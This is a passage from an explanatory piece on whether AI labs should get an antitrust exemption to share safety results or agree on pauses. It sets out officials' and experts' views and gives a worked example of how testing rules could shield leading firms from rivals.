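Woodward and Kanter leave room for technical cooperation, while Ferguson worries that an exemption would hurt smaller rivals. None of the four endorsed an agreement to slow down. Woodward's invitation may not last, because Trump nominated Adam Candeub in July to lead the division, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

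The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about labs that agree to slow down or coordinate their releases. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One argued that guidance is easier to correct than a statute when technology changes. The Chamber published the answers without names and didn't say how many experts replied, so the answers are better evidence of the range of arguments than of how widely each view is held.

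Guidance describes what the agencies plan to do, but unlike an exemption, it can't stop customers or state governments from suing. Judges may find it persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. Subscribers filed the September lawsuit, so a favorable meeting with the Justice Department wouldn't have prevented it.

The case for exempting the sharing of technical safety results from competition law seems weak. Officials say the law already allows it, and labs have shared some results without special protection. It's harder to know what they chose not to share on their lawyers' advice, and a narrow law on information sharing would reduce that caution with little harm to competition. By contrast, a lab that took the current law seriously would have good reason to avoid an agreed pause, even if the pause would make every lab and most of the public safer.

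### Could safety rules protect the leading firms?

Ferguson's accusation could be true even if the labs are sincere about safety, because a rule can reduce risk and also protect the companies that wrote it. In the first two-firm example, each firm earns 400. Suppose a testing rule adds 2 dollars to A's unit cost and 6 to B's, because A already has most of the staff and software it needs. A's profit rises to 427, so A would support the rule even if it made nobody safer. B's profit falls to 278, and customers pay about 62.70 instead of 60.

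Costs that don't depend on a company's size have a similar effect. A $20 million audit takes 0.1 percent of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, and 20 percent at one that earns $100 million. SEMATECH's minimum fee discouraged small chipmakers in the same way.

Critics have made this charge against the labs. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits to AI development. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". One of the Chamber's experts warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

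李 reports concerns that the planned standards body could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models, who might have little say in writing the standards. 李 also reports that Meta and many of these developers probably wouldn't face evaluation in the first round. At first, then, the rules would mostly burden the three companies that wrote them rather than keep out competitors. The danger would come later, when a smaller developer's model reached the threshold and had to pass tests designed around the leaders' products.

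If the body based that threshold on what a model can do, a small developer would face the cost only once its model posed a comparable danger. Public tests, audit fees that rise with revenue, and a vote for developers outside the founding group would also make the rules less useful as a barrier. The companies had announced none of these details by early December 2026.
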